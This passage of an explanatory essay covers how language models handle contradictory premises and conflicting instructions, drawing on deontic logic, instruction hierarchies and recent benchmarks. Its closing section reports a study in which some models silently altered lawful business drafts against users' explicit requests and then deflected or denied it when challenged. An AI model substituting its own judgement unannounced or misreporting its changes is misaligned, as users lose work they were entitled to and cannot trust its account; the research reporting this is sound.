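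It is also the opposite of what the instruction-tuned models did with X₅. A plausible explanation is that the premise about Tweety directly denies the conclusion in the question, whereas the premise about X₂ conflicts with a claim the model has to derive. A model could get the Tweety case "right" by looking for the conclusion among the premises, without reasoning about consistency.

Models that scored above 75 per cent on the standard problems when answering directly lost an average of 11 percentage points of accuracy when they reasoned step by step. One mistake was to treat "birds fly" as "all birds fly", which turns a harmless exception into a contradiction.

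### Explaining a contradiction away

People often respond to conflicting reports by looking for a way both could be true. For example, the bridge might be open to pedestrians but not to lorries. This replaces a contradictory scenario with a possible one and can change the practical conclusion. The clerk may no longer infer L, because on this reading the bridge is not open to lorries.

*Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) tests 13 models on this task, using 195 pairs of English sentences. In one example, Cassie hates coffee but buys it every day, perhaps because she has to fetch it for her colleagues. An explanation succeeds if it does not contradict the first sentence and if the two together make the second sentence likely. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, scoring 62.6 per cent when it reasoned before answering and 62.1 per cent when it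 did not. The smallest model scored 16 and 11 per cent respectively.

Without the ban on contradicting the first sentence, an explanation could succeed by explosion alone. When the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 reasoned before answering, 58 per cent of its explanations supported the second sentence, but only 33 per cent did so without contradicting the first.

Another model, Gemma 4 31B, judged the explanations. It matched human annotators 82 per cent of the time when two of them agreed, so the scores are approximate. Longer reasoning was associated with worse results, with 44 per cent lower odds of success for each doubling of output length, even after adjusting for how many people had seen a contradiction in the pair.

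Chan and colleagues count two sentences as contradictory if they are very unlikely to be true together. The human annotators did not unanimously judge any of the pairs contradictory. The task therefore measures how well a model can show that a contradiction is only apparent. If O and not-O are about the same bridge at the same time and in the same sense, no explanation can reconcile them, and a good model should identify such pairs as irreconcilable.

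### Suppositions that conflict with what a model has learned

Premises can also conflict with a model's knowledge instead of with each other. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to assess arguments purely on the premises provided. Some arguments had believable conclusions, while others had unbelievable ones, as in "All felines are cats, all cats are Siamese, so all felines are Siamese." This argument is valid, although its premises and conclusion are false.

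Across six sets of problems, the models scored an average of 72 per cent when the conclusion agreed with common knowledge and 58 per cent when the two conflicted. The models, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, date from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap may be smaller for newer ones.

There are at least three explanations for such a mistake. The model may reject the supposition, accept it but fail to infer what follows, or infer what follows but reject it as false. Joishy and colleagues believe that the models fail to set aside prior knowledge. Adding more steps to an argument did not widen the gap, which supports their view, since we might expect a wider gap if the models were losing track of the reasoning.

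However, the gap depended on the form of the argument. It was small for modus ponens and about 32 percentage points for disjunctive syllogism. A model has to accept false claims in both cases, so refusing to suppose them cannot fully explain the gap. Joishy and colleagues suggest that negation makes it harder for a model to keep its own knowledge out of the reasoning.

The gap fell to 7 points when the model was first asked whether a claim in the argument was true in reality and then, in a separate turn, asked to assess the argument. Putting both requests into one prompt did not help. This suggests that the models could often carry out the inference, but it does not show which of the other two failures had interfered.

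We could also ask the model whether, under the supposition, all cats are Siamese. If it answers no, it has not accepted the premise. Another test is to replace the animals with invented words, so that the model has no knowledge of them to set aside. A model that passes both tests but still rejects the original argument is probably judging the conclusion by whether it is true. Kirkpatrick and Sterken used invented kinds this way to study default reasoning, and found that the models' answers about them closely matched those about real kinds.

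None of this requires a model to reason about a logical impossibility. All cats could have been Siamese if the other breeds had died out. The templates that Joishy and colleagues used can also produce "some Siamese are not cats", which is stranger, because being a cat seems to be part of what "Siamese" means. But even that sentence is not contradictory in its logical form. The reported averages combine the two kinds of falsehood. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) argues that a model represents the two differently, which is another reason to test them separately.

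For a logically impossible supposition, we could ask a model to assess a pair of counterpossibles:

- If the bridge were both open and not open, it would be open.
- If the bridge were both open and not open, the museum would be shut.

A model that rejects both has probably refused the supposition. If it accepts both, either its answers fit Williamson's view that all counterpossibles are true, or it has inferred everything from the contradiction. A model that accepts only the first is reasoning from the impossible supposition as impossible-worlds semantics describes. Williamson could reply that it has only learned the rules of thumb that mislead people. Even so, the pair would distinguish accepting a supposition from being able to reason selectively within it, which the 72 and 58 per cent averages cannot do.

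### Competence or improbable text

If a model never concludes from the conflicting notes in the bridge file that the museum is shut, it may be following something like a paraconsistent logic. A simpler explanation is that training taught it to predict what people write, and people who find conflicting notes about a bridge hardly ever draw conclusions about a museum. The model would be just as unlikely to draw that conclusion from a consistent file.

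In the November 2026 benchmark, instruction-tuned models usually answered True to the question about X₅, just as they did when the premises were consistent. A clerk who read "the bridge is open" and skipped the next line would behave the same way. The clerk would not conclude that the museum is shut, but only because they missed the contradiction. Avoiding explosion can therefore be weak evidence that a model is able to reason from contradictory premises.

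The reasoning models provide better evidence of competence. Most of them nearly always answered True on consistent chains, but several answered Indeterminate on more than half of the problems where a premise denied X₂. A contradiction two steps away changed their answers, and not because the conclusion was improbable, since X₅ was the natural conclusion in both cases. These models can detect some hidden contradictions and withhold a conclusion because of them, but we still do not know which conclusions they would keep.

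We could test this by making M a natural conclusion too. The proof of explosion goes through "O or M", which nobody would think of inferring from O. Suppose that the file itself contains this sentence, perhaps because the council has said that it will keep either the bridge or the museum's closure notice in force. Then we can compare two files:

| The file contains | Does M follow in classical logic? | What a reasoner who contains the contradiction would infer |
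|---|---|---|
| not-O, "O or M" | yes | M |
| O, not-O, "O or M" | yes | not M on these grounds |

M is equally relevant to both files, so a model that infers it only from the first must be responding to the presence of O. This would be much stronger evidence than the model not mentioning the museum, but it would not single out one paraconsistent logic. With plain four-valued worlds, M follows from neither file, while the rules Qiana uses within a context yield M from both. A model that stopped at any conflict would pass this test too, so we should also ask whether the depot has staff.

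## Conflicting instructions

Language models also receive instructions. Suppose the haulage firm sets up a customer chatbot and gives the model a system message, a set of standing instructions that customers do not normally see. In it, the firm tells the model to reply only in French and to give the date whenever it gives ferry times. If a customer then asks to be given the ferry times in English, no reply can follow all of these instructions.

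The firm asked for French and the customer asked for English. Both facts hold at an ordinary possible world, ours, so a model that believes both has consistent beliefs, like a clerk who believes only that the file contains both O and not-O. If the firm had said that the bridge was open and the customer had said that it was not, one of them would have been wrong. But a belief is mistaken if it does not fit the world, whereas people give instructions so that someone will make the world fit them, so neither the firm nor the customer has said anything false here.

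The contradiction appears when we infer from each instruction that the model ought to carry it out. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) distinguishes norms, such as the rules in a legal code, from the obligations they generate when they apply. Norms can conflict without being inconsistent, but the paper's logic does not allow anyone to have both an obligation to do something and an obligation not to do it. So something must resolve a conflict between norms before they generate obligations.

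### Explosion among obligations

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. The standard version reuses Hintikka's clause for belief, but replaces the worlds an agent has not ruled out with ideal worlds, where everyone does what they ought to do:

> A is obligatory at w if and only if A is true at every world that is ideal relative to w.

Let F be "the reply is only in French", and let R be "the reply contains a recipe for onion soup", which nobody has asked for. A reply in English makes F false, so the customer's request makes not-F obligatory if we take it at face value. Explosion then takes two steps:

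1. F is obligatory. (from the firm's instruction)
2. Not-F is obligatory. (from the customer's request)
3. "F and not-F" is obligatory. (from 1 and 2)
4. R is obligatory. (from 3, because "F and not-F" entails R)

*Non-iterative Modal Logics are Coalgebraic* (2020) identifies the principles behind these steps. Line 3 follows by aggregation, the principle that if A and B are each obligatory, so is "A and B". Line 4 follows by monotonicity, the principle that whatever an obligatory sentence entails is also obligatory. By the same reasoning, the model is also obligated to leave the recipe out. In the semantics, there are no ideal worlds, just as the clerk had no accessible worlds in the standard model.

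Standard deontic logic normally excludes this case with axiom D, under which A and not-A cannot both be obligatory. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) objects that D turns two conflicting obligations into a contradiction. If we keep D and accept lines 1 and 2, our theory of the chatbot is inconsistent, and in classical logic it entails everything. To describe the conflict, we have to give up D and also block one of the two steps.

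### Four remedies for one conflict

A good remedy should leave out the recipe and keep the date. The customer wants the ferry times, and the firm wants the date included whenever the model gives times. Nobody disputes either instruction, and together they require the date.

We could count an impossible world as ideal. Suppose the only ideal world is an open world where the reply is only in French, is also in English, gives the times and the date, and contains no recipe. Then replying only in French and replying in English are both obligatory, and including a recipe is not. Giving the date is also obligatory, but only because we chose to include it in that world.

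Impossible worlds are less useful here than they were for belief. They stop the conflict from spreading to the recipe, but they do not determine which instruction the model should follow. The clerk's open world i describes a state of mind the clerk is really in, so it does not matter that i could never be actual. An obligation, however, should guide action, and nobody can write the reply that this ideal world contains. We could tell the model to get as close to the ideal as possible, but a French reply and an English reply each fall short in one respect. To decide which is closer, we would have to know whether the firm's wishes matter more than the customer's, which was the original question. We had the same difficulty with the two identical programs, where we had to choose a decision theory before we could rank the worlds.

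Another remedy is to give up aggregation. We give the firm and the customer separate sets of possible ideal worlds, and count a sentence as obligatory if it is true throughout at least one set. "F and not-F" is then not obligatory, and neither is the recipe. But the date is no longer obligatory. In some of the firm's ideal worlds the reply gives no times and so needs no date, and in some of the customer's it gives the times without the date. This remedy prevents a chatbot from combining instructions from different people, which it has to do in nearly every conversation.

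Reasoning from maximal consistent subsets does better. There are four instructions, and we get one maximal subset by dropping the request for English and another by dropping the instruction to use French. Both subsets entail that the reply should give the date. If a conclusion has to follow from only one subset, French and English are both obligatory. If it has to follow from every subset, neither language is obligatory, but the reply must still be in one of the two, so the model can choose either but can't reply in German.

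The philosopher John Horty treats reasons for action as defaults, rules that support a conclusion unless something defeats them. Two defaults matter here:

- If the firm asks for a language, use that language.
- If the customer asks for a language, use that language.

Both defaults apply, because the firm and the customer have each asked for a language. In Horty's theory, a stronger default defeats a weaker one when both apply and their conclusions conflict. If we rank the firm above the customer, the model should reply in French and include the times and the date. If we leave the defaults unranked, we get one set of conclusions for each language, and must again decide whether to accept a conclusion that is in only one set or require it to be in both.

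A defeated default still exists, so if the firm deletes its instruction about French, the customer's request takes effect. Horty also allows defaults about the ranking itself. The firm could add that customers may choose their own language, which would rank the customer above the firm on language and leave the firm first on everything else.

| Remedy | French obligatory? | English obligatory? | Date obligatory? | Recipe obligatory? |
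|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, without axiom D | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Impossible ideal world | yes | yes | only if stipulated | no |
| No aggregation across sources | yes | yes | no | no |
| Maximal consistent subsets, where one is enough | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Maximal consistent subsets, where all must agree | no | no | yes | no |
| Priorities, with the firm first | yes | no | yes | no |

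Only priorities select a language, and they do so because we supplied the ranking. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) similarly handles some of its dilemmas by adding rules from outside the logic, and the conclusions of these rules match our intuitive judgements about each case. We cannot determine by logic alone whether a firm's wishes should outweigh a customer's, so relying on outside information is hardly a fault.

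### Ranking instructions by source

AI developers have mostly settled conflicts between instructions by ranking their sources. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes training models to prioritize instructions from more privileged sources. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) mentions a 2025 method that marks each instruction's priority directly in the model's input.

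OpenAI's current rules are in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The latest version dates from 29 October 2026 and keeps five levels of authority:

| Level | Where the instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | the Model Spec | nothing in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI | only OpenAI |
| Developer | businesses that build on the model, and some defaults in the Spec | root and system instructions |
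| User | the person using the product, and some defaults in the Spec | any higher level |
| Guideline | other defaults in the Spec | any higher level, even implicitly through context |

Users and developers can also explicitly override the Spec's user-level defaults. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI reorganised the document around five values and placed this "chain of command" under the first, faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the previous one and judged the chain "fundamentally unchanged".

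OpenAI (2025) set out the procedure in detail in the October 2025 version. The model first collects every instruction that might apply and gives each one the level of its source. It then discards an instruction if any of these conditions holds:

- It conflicts with the wording or the intent of an applicable higher-level instruction.
- A later message at the same level supersedes it.
- It appears to be a mistake.

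The model should follow all the remaining instructions. In our example, the firm's instructions have developer authority, because OpenAI reserves the system level for itself. The customer's request for English has only user authority, so the model discards it and replies in French with the times and the date. This procedure closely resembles Horty's scheme and also supplies the missing step between conflicting norms and consistent obligations.

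Ranking by source cannot resolve every conflict. If two root-level principles conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. If a single message from the firm asks for only French and also for only English, the model cannot resolve the conflict by following the later message. It should try to work out what the firm intended, and state its assumptions or ask a question where appropriate.

### Where judgement comes in

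Even when the ranking is clear, the model has to interpret the higher-ranked instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a chatbot to give recipes and cooking advice, and a user asks for the latest sports news. The developer has not prohibited sports news, but the model should decline because the request goes against the spirit of the developer's instructions.

Considering the firm's intent can also favour the user. The firm may have asked for French simply because it expected French-speaking customers. If the customer is a lorry driver who cannot read French, the firm would probably prefer a reply in English. But it might have a legal reason to use French, and the model may not have that information.

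The 2026 version gives more guidance on interpreting people's wishes. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a preference the model has inferred from context must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. So if the model guesses from earlier conversations that a customer likes English, the firm's instruction still applies.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) describes a more difficult example. A user once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and now asks it to order a lava cake. Ranking instructions by who gave them does not help, because both came from the same user. A rule of following the latest instruction would favour ordering the cake, which may be exactly what the earlier instruction was meant to prevent. OpenAI counts both ordering it without checking and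 firmly refusing as violations. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company still prefers a chain of command to a model that follows whichever instructions it thinks best. If OpenAI trained models to choose instructions by the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions very broadly. The October 2026 text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, also warns against "a model that privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

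Anthropic relies more on judgement in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action. Under the constitution, too, the business generally prevails over the user in a genuine conflict, but Claude should first consider whether there is one. One of the constitution's examples is almost our case with the languages reversed. A business tells Claude to respond only in formal English, and a user writes in French. The business may have wanted formality and not thought about French speakers, or it may have wanted English whatever language the user wrote in. If Claude cannot tell, it might reply formally in both languages.

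Replying in both languages is a sensible compromise when the instruction is ambiguous, but it would not satisfy a firm that meant "only in French".

### Whether models follow the ranking

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, gave six models pairs of simple formatting instructions that could not both be followed. Putting one instruction in the system message and the other in the user's message did not reliably make the models give priority to the first. The models also had strong preferences for certain kinds of instruction, whichever had the higher rank. Careful prompting and fine-tuning brought only modest improvements. These models are now old, but the finding about preferences affects how we should test newer ones:

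| Firm asks for | Customer asks for | Reply if the model follows rank | Reply if the model simply prefers English |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | English | French | English |
| English | French | English | English |

A model that ignores the rank of instructions can still give the right answer half the time, so a test has to present each pair of instructions twice, with the ranks swapped the second time.

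*How Language Models Choose Sides* describes conflicts over output format in which the model followed the user by default, even though the system message should have taken priority. A probe at layer 12 could distinguish cases where the model followed the system message from cases where it followed the user, with a balanced accuracy of 0.97. This shows that the activations contain information about which instruction the model follows, but not that the model uses that information.

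OpenAI has also released its own set of scenarios to measure how well models follow the Spec, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). OpenAI reports that compliance has improved over successive models, although part of the increase comes from judging older models by newer rules. It acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Whether models disclose the conflict

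Telling people about a conflict is especially useful when the instructions have equal authority, because the ranking cannot decide between them. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested this by giving models two conflicting personas. Some prompts asked directly whether the personas were compatible, while others set an ordinary task:

| Prompt | Said the personas were incompatible | Mentioned only a tension | Mentioned no conflict |
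|---|---|---|---|
| Question about compatibility | 33% | 63% | 4% |
| Ordinary task | 7% | 43% | 50% |

Every model mentioned the conflict more often when asked about it than when not asked, but the gap varied widely. It was largest for Llama 3.1 8B, which acknowledged the conflict in nearly all the direct checks but rarely during a task. Gemini Flash-Lite was more likely than the other models to mention the conflict without being asked.

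The study concludes that a simple inability to recognise the conflict cannot explain these results. This seems right, although the direct question is a strong hint. To interpret the 96 per cent of responses that raised a conflict, we would also need the false-alarm rate for compatible personas. A model that can find a conflict when someone points to it may still fail to look for one during another task.

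Models can also depart from a single clear instruction without saying so. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. A response counted as a silent override if it weakened or changed what the user had asked for without flagging the change. Claude Opus 5.5 did this on 42.8 per cent of the prompts and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7 per cent. The other 13 models averaged 5.8 per cent, with Gemini 4 Neon the highest at 13.8 per cent.

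These conflicts are between an instruction and the model's own judgement, so a ranking of firms and customers would not resolve them. The comparison does not separate the effect of the constitution from the models' other differences, so it does not show that Anthropic's greater reliance on judgement caused the difference. A model can also use its judgement without concealing it. If it disagrees with a payment term, it can draft the term as requested and put its objection in a separate note, which AlShikh would not have counted as an override.

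AlShikh then challenged Claude about 65 of the overrides, over four turns each. In 75.4 per cent of cases Claude explicitly admitted that it had substituted its own judgement, and in 20.0 per cent it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. The admissions are weak evidence that Claude knew it was doing this when it wrote the draft, because a model may also concede a point when someone keeps pressing it.
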